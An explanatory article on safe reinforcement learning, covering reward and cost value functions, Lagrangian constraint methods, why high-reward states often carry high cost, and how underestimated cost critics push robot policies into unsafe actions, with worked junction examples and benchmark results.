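# When high-reward states are also high-risk: reward values, cost values and the policies that follow them

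## What are reward values and cost values, and how does a policy use them?

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by trial and error where errors do harm. The agent might be a warehouse robot, a driving program, or a simulated version of either. It usually receives two signals, a reward for progress at its task and a cost for causing damage or breaking a rule. From experience, it learns to estimate separately how much reward and how much cost are still to come from any situation.

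Reward and cost estimates are often high in the same places. For example, the fastest line through a corner passes close to the barrier. An agent that goes where it predicts the most reward will therefore tend to go where it is likely to do harm, especially if its cost estimates are too low. Designers' options for preventing this depend on how the agent forms its estimates and how it acts on them.

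### States, actions and two kinds of value

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step the agent is in some state s, a description of its present situation. For a robot, this might be its position, its speed and the distances to nearby objects. The agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A policy may be random, giving each action a probability. If the state contains everything about the past that affects the future, the loop is a Markov decision process.

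A constrained Markov decision process adds a nonnegative cost c at each step and a limit d on the expected total cost. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this framework as the field's standard way to state safety requirements. They pointed to engineering practice, where making a system safe mostly means keeping it away from hazards. They also expected cost functions to carry over between tasks better than reward functions do, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. They considered a simple penalty inside the reward a poor substitute, partly because nobody can tell before training how large it should be.

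An agent receives rewards and costs one step at a time, but a sensible decision depends on the total still to come. Most methods discount that total by multiplying a reward or cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as a collision now.

The reward value of a state is the discounted total of reward that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy:

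V_r(s) = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …], starting in s and following π

The E stands for an average over chance, both in the environment and in the policy's own choices. Q_r(s, a) is the same quantity for an action: the agent starts in s, takes action a whatever the policy would have done, and follows π from then on. Putting c in place of r gives the cost values V_c(s) and Q_c(s, a). The constrained problem is then to find the policy that solves

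maximise E[V_r(s_0)] subject to E[V_c(s_0)] ≤ d

where s_0 is the state in which an episode begins.

All four values satisfy equations named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which split a long future into one step and the rest:

Q_r(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V_r(s′)]

Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γE[V_c(s′)]

V_r(s) is in turn the average of Q_r(s, a) over the actions that the policy might take in s, and V_c(s) is the same average of Q_c(s, a). For a given policy, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, the values are the only solution of these equations. There is also a version for the best possible policy, which replaces the average over actions by a maximum:

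Q_r*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[max Q_r*(s′, a′)], with the maximum taken over the next action a′

Cost values have no equally natural counterpart to the maximum over next actions used for reward values. Taking the minimum would give the cost of the most cautious policy available, which a reward-seeking agent does not follow. Every value belongs to some policy, so if an agent pairs the highest attainable reward with the lowest attainable cost, there may be no single policy that achieves both.

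### A junction with three options

To illustrate the conflict, suppose a delivery robot starts its run at a junction, where it can take a shortcut through a crowded yard, take a detour around it, or wait. In this invented example, the shortcut has a reward value of 10 and a cost value of 4, the detour has 7 and 1, and waiting has 0 and 0. The cost limit is 2.

If the robot has to make the same choice every time, the detour is the best it can do within the limit. The shortcut is a *tempting* policy, meaning that it breaks the limit but collects more reward than any policy within the limit can. Waiting is safe but achieves nothing, and cautious methods sometimes settle on it.

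### Learning the values

The example gives the values, but a real agent has to estimate them. It uses a critic, a learned function that takes a state (and usually an action) and predicts the total reward or cost. Critics today are nearly always neural networks, and a safe agent has at least one for reward and one for cost.

The obvious way to train a critic would be to run each episode to the end, add up what happened and correct the prediction. Most methods do something quicker. They take one step, see what it cost, and let the critic's own estimate for the next state stand in for everything after that. This is bootstrapping, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes as estimating a value from subsequent estimates. For the cost value of a state the update is

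V_c(s) ← V_c(s) + α[c + γV_c(s′) − V_c(s)]

where α is a learning rate. The part in square brackets is the gap between the new target, c + γV_c(s′), and the old estimate.

Suppose the critic predicts a cost of 1 in some state. The robot takes a step, incurs no cost, and arrives in a state where the critic predicts a cost of 4. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 4 = 3.96. With α = 0.1, the estimate for the first state rises from 1 to about 1.3, even though the robot has not hit anything. Over many steps, the predicted cost spreads back from the place where harm occurs to the states that lead there, so the robot can learn to turn away early.

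The same mechanism also spreads errors. If the critic had wrongly predicted 0 for the next state, the estimate would have fallen from 1 to 0.9, and the critic would then have used that lower figure to update its estimates for earlier states. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the failure of some safe agents to this spread of errors. The problem is worse in offline learning, where the agent has only recorded data and cannot try actions to check its estimates. The critic may have to score out-of-distribution actions, which the data hardly contain, and nothing in training corrects its mistakes.

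### From values to actions

When there are only a few possible actions, the most direct way for a policy to use a critic is to score every action and take the best. At the junction, an agent that uses only Q_r takes the shortcut.

A robot arm or a steering wheel allows infinitely many actions, so the agent cannot score them all. But because the critic is a neural network, a program can compute how the score would change if the action changed slightly, then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the score. This method, called gradient ascent on the critic, relies on the critic's slope at the current action, and that slope can be wrong even where the score is about right. In offline learning, designers usually add a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

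A related but more cautious method only copies actions from the data, giving more weight to those with a high advantage, Q_r(s, a) − V_r(s), which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The weight is commonly the exponential of the advantage divided by a constant. If the constant is 1 and the critic overrates an action by 2, the action's weight is more than 7 times too large. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* that the variance of the resulting updates grows exponentially with the error in the advantage. Their own method uses the critic's gradient, and the variance of its updates grows only in proportion to the variance of the critic's error.

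An agent can also use critics as filters. A generator proposes several candidate actions, and the agent discards those whose predicted cost is too high before choosing among the rest. At the junction, removing every option with Q_c above 2 leaves the detour and waiting, and the agent picks the detour because its reward value is higher. FOCAL, a method from Keswani and colleagues, has a step of this kind when the trained agent runs. It samples several actions and then filters them with its learned critics.

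Finally, some systems plan whole trajectories. A generative model trained on recorded runs drafts a sequence of future states and actions, often by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in stages. At each stage, the critics can steer the draft towards higher reward value or lower cost value, while the model's training keeps the plan realistic. Repeated clean-up slows the agent's responses, so Keswani and colleagues chose a generator that produces an action in a single pass.

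In all of these methods, a critic's estimates determine what the agent does. The methods differ in how much damage a wrong estimate can do, and in whether the cost critic's estimates are used separately or combined with the reward critic's into a single score.

### Putting a price on cost

The commonest way to blend them is the Lagrangian, a standard device for optimisation under constraints. It replaces the two values by one score,

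Q_r − λ(Q_c − d)

in which λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a price per unit of cost. The policy maximises this score for the current price. The table gives the scores at the junction.

| Price λ | Shortcut | Detour | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 0.5 | 9 | 7.5 | 1 | Shortcut |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 4 | Detour |
| 8 | −6 | 15 | 16 | Waiting |

The robot takes the shortcut when the weight on cost is below 1, takes the detour when it is between 1 and 7, and stays where it is when it is above 7. At a fixed weight, the term with d adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent uses this term to detect when the weight is wrong.

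Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the agent adjusts it during training. The textbook by Bista (2026), *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual rule:

λ ← [λ + η(J_c − d)]₊

Here J_c is the policy's expected total cost, η is a step size, and the plus sign means that λ never falls below zero. λ rises when J_c is above the limit and falls when it is below. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compares λ to a penalty knob. It also notes that a large λ can destabilise learning by forcing big steps, and it divides the whole objective by 1 + λ to make them smaller.

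Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that values add linearly if reward and cost share a discount factor. The value of the combined signal r − λc is then exactly V_r − λV_c. If λ is fixed, one critic trained on the combined signal would be enough. Agents generally keep two critics because λ changes and because they need a separate cost value to compare with d.

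Suppose the rule is applied at the junction with η = 0.3, starting from λ = 0. The robot takes the shortcut, whose cost is 2 above the limit, so λ rises to 0.6. The robot still chooses the shortcut, and λ rises to 1.2. At that value it chooses the detour, whose cost is 1 below the limit, so λ drops to 0.9 and the robot returns to the shortcut. From there λ cycles through 0.9, 1.5 and 1.2 indefinitely, and the robot takes the shortcut once in every three runs.

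This kind of oscillation is familiar in practice, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as intrinsic to methods that alternate between updating the policy and updating the Lagrange multiplier. Even so, the robot's average here meets the constraint. One shortcut and two detours have an average cost of (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2, exactly the limit, and an average reward of 8, compared with 7 for the detour alone. A policy that took the shortcut at random with probability one third would be the true optimum of the constrained problem. Because the limit applies to the average cost, the best policy can include taking the dangerous route occasionally.

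### Limits on the average and limits at every step

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the cost represents. A limit on expected total cost suits gearbox wear but is poorly suited to collisions with pedestrians, because a policy with a cost of 2 in every episode and a policy with a cost of 20 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest count as equally good under it.

Wachi and colleagues collect seven ways of writing the safety requirement. The mildest is the limit on expected total cost just described. A stricter one limits the expected cost at each time step separately, so low cost at some steps cannot offset high cost at others. A still stricter one requires the cost to stay below a threshold at every step with probability 1. Some of these forms are related, because the chance of ever entering an unsafe state can be no larger than the expected number of visits to unsafe states.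 An average limit of 0.05 visits per episode therefore keeps that chance at or below 5%, but a limit of 25 visits does not constrain it, since a probability can never exceed 1.

At the junction, the average cost limit of 2 allows the robot to take the shortcut a third of the time. If the rule is instead that no step may ever incur any cost, the robot can only wait. Even the detour is ruled out, because its expected cost is 1 and costs are never negative, so some runs along it must incur a cost.

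Requirements at every step also call for a different kind of value. The survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, covers methods whose critics record the worst violation on the way ahead in place of a discounted sum:

V_h(s) = min over policies of the largest h(s_t) at any future step t

Here h measures how badly a state violates the rule. Keswani and colleagues, for example, set it to −1 for a state without cost and to 25 for a state with any cost. If V_h(s) is zero or less, some policy can avoid violations from s onwards, and the states where this holds make up the feasible region. Because the formula takes a minimum, V_h gives the prospects of an agent that does its utmost to stay safe, whereas V_c gives those of the agent as it actually behaves.

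Limits on average cost are nevertheless the most common. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call the expected discounted total the most widely adopted constraint and use it in *CRAX*, a recent set of fast simulated tasks. They count a policy as safe if its average cost stays below 25 per episode. In tasks where each violating step costs 1, a "safe" policy may therefore break the rule more than twenty times in an episode. The limit of 25 applies to an undiscounted total, which is easy to confuse with the discounted totals that critics use. An undiscounted cost of 25, spread evenly over 1,000 steps, has a discounted value of only about 2.5 when γ is 0.99.

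### The test suites

Most of the experimental evidence comes from a few collections of simulated tasks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) has 18 main environments in which a robot drives to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box, with the layout shuffled at the start of every episode. Its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), keeps the old robots and tasks and adds new ones, including runners that earn reward for speed but incur cost for going too fast. Other costs come from entering a hazard zone, touching a pillar or knocking into a fragile vase. The standard for offline learning is DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It holds more than 75,000 recorded trajectories from 38 tasks in three simulators, one of them for driving. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) replaces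 sensor readings with first-person images from the video game *Doom*. Its six scenarios, each at three levels of difficulty, include leaping between platforms over lava and climbing down a cave without a damaging fall. Each scenario has a version with a cost budget and another in which any violation has immediate consequences.

In DSRL, Liu and colleagues normalise a policy's cost by dividing it by the limit, after adding a small constant to both so that the limit can be zero. A normalised cost of 1 or below means that the policy kept to the limit, and 3 means roughly three times the permitted cost. Each published figure is an average over three different limits, three training runs per limit and 20 test episodes, so a policy can score below 1 overall and still have broken the tightest limit. Keswani and colleagues aim for a stricter standard by training their critic on violations at single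 steps, but the DSRL tasks on which they test it score total cost, so a policy can pass them despite violations at many steps.

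## Why do states with high reward value often have high cost value?

States with high reward value often have high cost value in large part because of the tasks themselves. A robot earns reward for reaching a destination, and getting there quickly tends to mean going fast, passing close to things, or taking a forbidden route.

### How a task ties reward to harm

Speed is the clearest example of something that can raise both reward and cost. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo et al., 2023) gives the formulas for a family of simulated Run tasks, in which a car, a drone or a four-legged "ant" runs down a track between two boundaries. Apart from a small term specific to each robot, the reward at each step is how much closer the robot gets to a distant target, which is in effect its forward speed. The robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which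 its speed exceeds a threshold, and another cost of 1 at every step on which it is outside the boundaries. Running slightly faster than the threshold therefore earns slightly more reward at every step but also incurs a cost each time.

In the Circle tasks, the robot earns reward for driving around a target circle, but part of the circle lies out of bounds. The reward is the robot's speed around the centre times its distance from the centre, divided by 1 plus its distance from the target circle. Suppose, for illustration, that the circle has a radius of 10 and the boundaries lie 6 to either side of the centre. A robot that follows the circle at speed v earns 10v per step but is out of bounds for about 59% of the lap. A robot that drives at the same speed in a circle of radius 6 stays in bounds but earns only 6v / (1 + 4) = 1.2v per step.

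In other tasks, an agent can earn more by taking a shorter route, waiting less or carrying more. In one of the *Doom* tasks in HASARD, by Tomilin and colleagues, an agent at the top of a cave can take a staircase or leap to the bottom. Leaping is quicker but injures the agent. In another task, an agent that shoots explosive barrels finishes sooner if it doesn't wait for bystanders to move away. In a third, an agent collects weapons, and the heavier ones earn more reward but push it past its carrying capacity.

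Discounting extends these links to the states that come before the harm. Suppose a goal with a reward of 10 lies 20 steps ahead, and a puddle with a cost of 4 lies 10 steps ahead on the same path. With γ = 0.99, a robot that keeps to the path has a reward value of about 8.2 and a cost value of about 3.6. Each step toward the puddle raises both by about 1%, until they reach about 9.0 and 4 there. After the puddle, the cost value drops to zero while the reward value keeps rising, so the state with the highest reward value is right beside the goal, where the robot is safe.

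### Tempting policies

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) formalize the conflict in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, having found no formal account in earlier work. A policy is permitted if its expected total cost is at most the limit d. A policy is tempting if it earns more reward than the best permitted policy, which is the permitted policy with the highest reward.

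The paper's first lemma is that every tempting policy breaks the cost limit. A tempting policy earns more reward than the best policy that keeps to the limit, so it can't keep to the limit itself.

Many policies exceed the cost limit without earning a high reward. At the junction from the earlier example, a robot that takes the shortcut 60% of the time and otherwise waits has an expected cost of 2.4, which is above the limit of 2, and an expected reward of 6, which is below the detour's 7.

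The lemma follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, it means that once an agent has the best permitted policy, any change that raises its expected reward must also take it over the limit, whether the change comes from a training step, a faulty sensor or a critic's mistake.

### Why the best permitted policy spends the whole limit

The second lemma is that if a tempting policy exists, the best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly d. The proof mixes two policies. Suppose the best permitted policy had a cost C* below d, and take any tempting policy, with cost C′. At the start of each episode, let the agent toss a weighted coin and follow the tempting policy with probability

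α = (d − C*) / (C′ − C*)

and the best permitted policy otherwise. The mixture has an expected cost of exactly d, so it is permitted. It also earns more than the best permitted policy, because in some episodes it follows a policy that earns more and in the others it does equally well. That is impossible, so C* cannot be below d.

At the junction, the proportion of shortcuts in the mixture is α = (2 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 1/3, which gives a cost of 2 and a reward of 8, as found earlier. A higher proportion of shortcuts would increase both the reward and the cost.

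The lemma depends on which policies the agent can choose from. A robot that must make the same choice on every run cannot pick its route by tossing a coin, so its best permitted policy is the detour, which uses only half of its cost limit. Liu and colleagues solve this by letting the policy remember the result of a coin toss. They add that most environments don't need the extra memory, because costs vary continuously and some ordinary policy will have a cost of exactly d. This argument is incomplete, because a policy with a cost of exactly d need not be the one with the highest reward.

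*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for problems with finitely many states and actions. The proof considers all policies that choose actions at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and it assumes that every policy with the highest possible reward violates the cost limit. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Averaging the frequencies of two policies always gives the frequencies of another policy of the same kind, so policies can be mixed without having to remember the result of a coin toss. The paper cautions that the result applies to neural networks only if the network can represent a policy as good as the best one.

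Where the lemma holds, an optimal agent has no safety margin, so even a slight increase in its expected cost would push it over the limit.

### What a small step towards reward does to cost

Training usually changes a policy's parameters a little at a time, so what matters is whether a small step towards more reward also raises cost.

Let g_r be the reward gradient, which lists how fast expected reward changes with each of the policy's parameters, and let g_c be the same list for cost. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the two can conflict in methods that alternate between improving reward and reducing cost, so that one kind of step undoes some of the other's work. Fan and colleagues state the condition precisely. A small step of size α along g_r changes the expected cost by approximately

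α⟨g_r, g_c⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add up the results. If the inner product is positive, the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and following reward raises cost.

A policy with two parameters might have reward gradient g_r = (3, 1) and cost gradient g_c = (2, −1). Their inner product is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. A step of size 0.1 along g_r raises reward by about 1 and cost by about 0.5. This increase in cost is avoidable, because a small step in the direction (1, 2) also raises reward and its first-order effect on cost is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0.

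Suppose the best permitted policy has an expected cost equal to the limit, and the gradients there meet the usual regularity conditions. Then the reward and cost gradients are parallel, with g_r = λg_c, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, so no small change to the policy can raise reward without also raising cost. At the junction, a robot that takes the shortcut with probability p and the detour otherwise has an expected reward of 7 + 3p and an expected cost of 1 + 3p. Both have slope 3 in p, so λ = 1. This is also the penalty per unit of cost at which the robot's preference switches from the shortcut to the detour.

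The same alignment lets a cautious agent exchange unused cost allowance for reward. Fan and colleagues show that spending a small fraction β of the unspent allowance raises reward by about

β × (d − J_c) × ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ⟨g_c, g_c⟩

where J_c is the policy's expected cost. A robot that always takes the detour has an allowance of 1 left. Spending half of it buys 0.5 of reward, which the robot gets by taking the shortcut one time in six. On a navigation task from Safety-Gymnasium, their method, which steers cost towards the limit from either side, earned more than two others that settled well below it. One task is thin evidence, but the result fits the theory.

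Reward and cost can also rise together in planners that generate whole trajectories. In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steer each draft trajectory along the gradient of a learned reward predictor. If that gradient has a positive inner product with the trajectory's cost gradient, the steering also raises cost. They call this effect reward-induced cost drift and counter it by relabelling rewards.

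Their planner has a separate control that conditions each draft on the cost limit. On simulated driving tasks, with that control at its weakest setting, making the reward steering eight times stronger raised normalised reward from 0.39 to 0.51, but it also raised normalised cost from 0.14 to 1.84, where anything above 1 breaks the limit. When they made the conditioning eight times stronger as well, cost stayed within the limit, never exceeding 0.21, but the strongest reward steering then gave a reward of only 0.31.

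### Dangerous states and careless policies

All of these values depend on the policy as well as the state. The same junction has a cost value of 4 for a robot that always takes the shortcut and 0 for one that always waits.

A high cost value can mean that the state itself is dangerous, because no policy starting from it is safe, or only that the current policy takes avoidable risks.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines two sets of states. The safe set contains every state that currently breaks no rule. The feasible set of a policy contains only the states from which that policy will never break one. A state can therefore be in the safe set but outside a policy's feasible set, because following the policy from that state would eventually break a rule.

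A car that travels at 30 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 30² / (2 × 8), or about 56 metres, to stop. If it is 40 metres from a wall, it has not hit anything yet, but no policy can stop it in time, so the state is outside the feasible region. At 100 metres, the car can still stop, so the state is inside the feasible region. If the driver never brakes, the cost value there is still high, but that is due to the driver's policy.

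A cost critic trained on the driver who never brakes will give both states a high cost value. Hao and colleagues propose a different measure, which ranges from 0 to 1. In its simplest form it equals γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation, so with γ = 0.99 a violation 69 steps ahead scores about 0.5. For deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, the measure is zero exactly where the policy stays safe forever. Like the cost critic's value, it depends on the current policy. Finding the states that are dangerous under every policy requires taking the best case over all policies, as the feasibility value V_h does.

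Reward-seeking creates part of the overlap between the two values. When a state offers a profitable but harmful option, an agent that exploits every opportunity will take it, which gives the state both a high reward value and a high cost value. A more cautious agent would have lower values of both kinds in the same state. HASARD's designers made every cost avoidable, so a high cost value at the start of an episode is due to the agent's policy. Once the agent has leapt off a high ledge, however, the state itself is dangerous, because no later action can undo the fall.

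An agent should turn away before it reaches a state that is itself dangerous, but if the high cost comes from a careless policy, it only needs to act differently once it gets there. An agent that learned to avoid the junction could take neither the shortcut nor the detour.

### An experiment that raised reward value

The first lemma suggests that if a trained policy is close to the best permitted one, pushing it towards higher reward should raise its cost. Liu and colleagues tested this in their 2022 paper. They trained agents with a Lagrange multiplier on the Run and Circle tasks, then shifted the agents' observations within a small fixed range, choosing the shifts that most raised the estimated reward value of the resulting actions. The shifts changed only the robot's readings of its position and speed, not the true values. The figures are averages over 50 episodes and 5 random seeds.

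| Task | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 625 | 0.16 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 359 | 0 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |

In four of the six tasks, reward and cost both rose. In Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, cost rose while reward fell. The lemma cannot explain these two results because it covers only policies that earn more reward than the best permitted policy. A likely reason for them is that the critic scores each action as if the agent will behave normally afterwards, but the disturbance continued throughout the episode. In Drone-Circle, reward fell by more than four fifths, so the disturbance seems to have broken the policy rather than drawn the agent toward higher reward.

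Disturbance alone does not explain the rise in cost. Liu and colleagues also tried shifts that changed the agents' actions as much as possible, whatever the effect on reward. These reduced reward but did little to raise cost, and in Car-Circle they raised it less than random shifts did. This may be because agents that earn less also stay away from the risky regions. In Car-Run and Drone-Run, shifts aimed at raising cost raised it no more than shifts aimed at raising reward. In Ant-Run they raised it less, with a cost of 66 compared with 121.

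In Car-Run, the researchers also trained six agents in various ways to withstand disturbed observations, then exposed these and the ordinary agent to the reward-raising shifts. Two of the seven ended with rewards below 561, the ordinary agent's undisturbed score, and had average costs of 0.04 or less. The other five ended above 561, with costs between 2.7 and 184. If 561 is roughly the most that a permitted policy can earn in this task, the lemma predicts a dividing line like this. Without any disturbance, the two safe agents earned only 506 and 498, which left room for their rewards to rise without passing 561.

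### Reward and cost in recorded data

Researchers can also compare reward and cost in recorded runs, without disturbing an agent's sensors. For the Constrained Decision Transformer, a model that generates actions to match a requested reward and cost, Liu and colleagues trained agents under a gradually loosened cost limit and plotted each run's total reward against its total cost. In most of the tasks, the highest reward found at each cost level increases with cost.

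They summarise each plot by comparing the highest-reward run with a cost of at most 10 to the highest-reward run with a cost of at least 10. The higher-cost run earned more reward, by a margin of 28% of the highest reward in the data in Drone-Run, 21% in Drone-Circle, 6% in Car-Circle, 4% in Ant-Run and only 0.5% in Car-Run. They attribute the weak trend in Car-Run to the task being easy, so that the safety rule hardly prevents the agent from earning a high reward.

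This seems to conflict with the disturbance experiment, in which the Car-Run agent gained 11% more reward by breaking the rules. The results may differ because the recorded Car-Run data came from training under limits between 5 and 80, while the disturbed agent's cost reached 184. A curve that is nearly flat over the recorded range could still rise beyond it.

The plots have other limitations as evidence. The trend describes the highest-reward run at each cost, and many costly runs earned little reward. The agents that produced the data were trading cost for reward as their cost limits changed, so the trend reflects their training as well as the task. A single run can also combine high reward with low cost because of a lucky start, whereas a tempting policy has to earn more reward on average.

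### How general is the conflict?

The benchmarks contain this conflict by design. In HASARD, for example, Tomilin and colleagues attached costs to greedy strategies. In one task, an agent fires rockets at distant targets among neutral creatures. On the easiest level, an agent that ignored cost earned a reward of 79 at a cost of 41, while the best agent that stayed within the cost limit of about 5 earned 43. Tightening the limit on that level reduced a Lagrangian agent's reward, although in some tasks the loss was out of proportion to the change. These results show how strong the conflict can be, but not how often it occurs outside benchmarks.

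Papers on safe reinforcement learning also tend to leave out tasks where reward and cost don't conflict. As Liu and colleagues note, if no policy is tempting, meaning none can earn more reward by exceeding the cost limit, an agent can ignore the cost signal in training and maximise reward, because its best policy will keep to the limit anyway. Raising the limit from 2 to 4 at the junction removes the conflict, because the shortcut is then permitted and the robot takes it with or without a limit.

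Changing the reward can have the same result. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for taking the shortcut only if it makes it through the yard, and there is a 40% chance that it crashes and the run ends with no reward. The shortcut's expected reward is then 6, less than the detour's 7, so the robot prefers the detour on reward alone. The conflict arises only when harm leaves the reward largely intact.

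In the Constrained Decision Transformer paper, Liu and colleagues removed the conflict between reward and cost from the recorded Ant-Run and Drone-Run data. They deleted runs that exceeded the cost limit and earned more reward than runs whose cost was right at the limit. They then trained three ordinary offline methods, which all ignore cost, on both the original and the filtered data. The table shows normalised cost and reward, averaged over the two tasks.

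| Method | Cost, all data | Cost, reduced data | Reward, all data | Reward, reduced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 3.58 | 0.97 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| BCQ | 4.20 | 0.85 | 79.0 | 62.5 |
| BEAR | 1.08 | 0.28 | 66.6 | 58.7 |

All three methods met the cost limit on average once the highest-reward runs were also safe, though BCQ still exceeded it in Ant-Run and the Decision Transformer narrowly exceeded it in Drone-Run. The methods had no information about cost in either condition, so the improvement must have come from the data.

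The weapon-collecting task in HASARD is an exception to the usual pattern. On the second level, the agent that ignored cost earned a reward of 4.2 at a cost of 100, while an agent that subtracted cost from its reward earned 7.6 at a cost of 6. On the third level, the agent that ignored cost again earned less than several agents that took cost into account. These results contradict Tomilin and colleagues' statement that the agent that ignores cost sets the upper bound on reward in every task.

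This may be because an agent that exceeds the carrying limit moves more slowly, which hampers its work, and because the third level adds decoy items that weigh it down and give no reward. The agent may also have learned poorly and missed a better policy, so these results do not prove that breaking the limit can't earn more reward on those levels. On the first level, where the whole map is visible and there are no decoys, the agent that ignored cost did earn the most reward, 9.7 against 9.0 for the best agent within the limit.

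## How do errors in cost estimates lead a policy into unsafe states?

The best permitted policy often reaches its cost limit, which leaves no room for error, and a critic's estimates always contain some error. Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out, because the agent chooses its actions by comparing the estimates, and an action whose cost estimate is too low is more likely to be chosen.

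### Why the lowest estimate is usually too low

Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 3, and the critic's error for each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is correct on average, but the lower of the two is 2 in three cases out of four and 4 only when both errors are positive, so it averages 2.5. An agent that always takes the action with the lower estimate therefore underestimates its cost by 0.5 on average.

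The general rule, for errors ε_a that average zero, is

E[min (Q_c(s, a) + ε_a)] ≤ min Q_c(s, a), with both minimums taken over the actions a

It holds because the lowest estimate can't exceed the estimate for the truly cheapest action, which averages the true minimum.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the mirror image of this rule for rewards. They studied Q-learning, which trains its critic on the highest estimate among the next actions. If n actions have the same true value and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, each update overshoots by an average of

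γε(n − 1) / (n + 1)

With five actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bias is 0.66. By symmetry, an agent that takes the minimum of n cost estimates underestimates the cost by the same amount. The bias is largest when the actions are equally good, and it disappears when one action is so much better than the others that no error can change which one the agent picks. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be close to its largest in fine-grained navigation, where many slightly different movements lead to about equally good places. Many standard safety tasks involve this kind of navigation.

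Most safe agents don't train their cost critics on a minimum, so the argument needs another step. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, supply it for agents that adjust their policy to reduce estimated cost whenever they are over the limit. Let π be the policy after one small step guided by the true cost values, and π̂ the policy after a step guided by the critic. Writing Q̂_c for the critic's estimate and averaging over states, the argument is that

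Q̂_c(π̂) ≤ Q̂_c(π) ≤ Q_c(π) ≤ Q_c(π̂)

The first inequality holds because π̂ took the step that most reduces the estimate, and the last because π took the step that most reduces the true cost. The middle one is the assumption that the critic does not already overestimate the cost of π. The argument therefore implies that a critic whose estimates start out roughly right or too low will underestimate the cost, but one whose estimates start out far too high could continue to overestimate it.

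An agent that weighs estimated reward against estimated cost tends to choose actions whose reward is overestimated and whose cost is underestimated. Suppose ten actions have the same true reward and the same true cost, the reward and cost critics make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent maximises Q_r − λQ_c. If λ = 0, cost errors do not affect the choice, so the chosen action's cost error averages zero. If λ = 1, the critics overestimate the chosen action's reward by 1.09 on average and underestimate its cost by the same amount. If λ = 4, the cost critic underestimates its cost by 1.49 on average. Raising λ makes the agent more cautious, but it also makes the agent select more strongly for actions whose cost is underestimated.

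### How the error spreads to earlier states

Bootstrapping passes a low cost estimate back to earlier states, and Wu and colleagues point out that a small bias can build up into a large one. If each step adds a shortfall of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate ten steps back is about 0.95 too low, and the shortfall approaches 9.9 as the number of steps grows. By comparison, the usual benchmark limit of 25 per episode is only about 2.5 after discounting. The 9.9 figure is a worst case because it assumes the same bias at every step and no correction.

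Large errors occur in practice. Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot to reach a goal that gave a reward of 1, the most it could ever receive. With one type of network, the learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more.

### From a low estimate to an unsafe choice

Suppose an agent has ten actions, each with a true cost of 3, and the cost limit is 2. The errors in the critic's cost estimates are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1. Each action has a 16% chance of an error below −1, which would make it look permitted. The probability that at least one looks permitted is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%, and the lowest of the ten estimates averages 1.46.

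| Unsafe actions considered | Chance that one looks permitted, error 1 | Chance that one looks permitted, error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% |

Halving the critic's error helps a great deal when an agent considers ten actions but much less when it considers a hundred, so an agent that considers more actions needs a more accurate critic.

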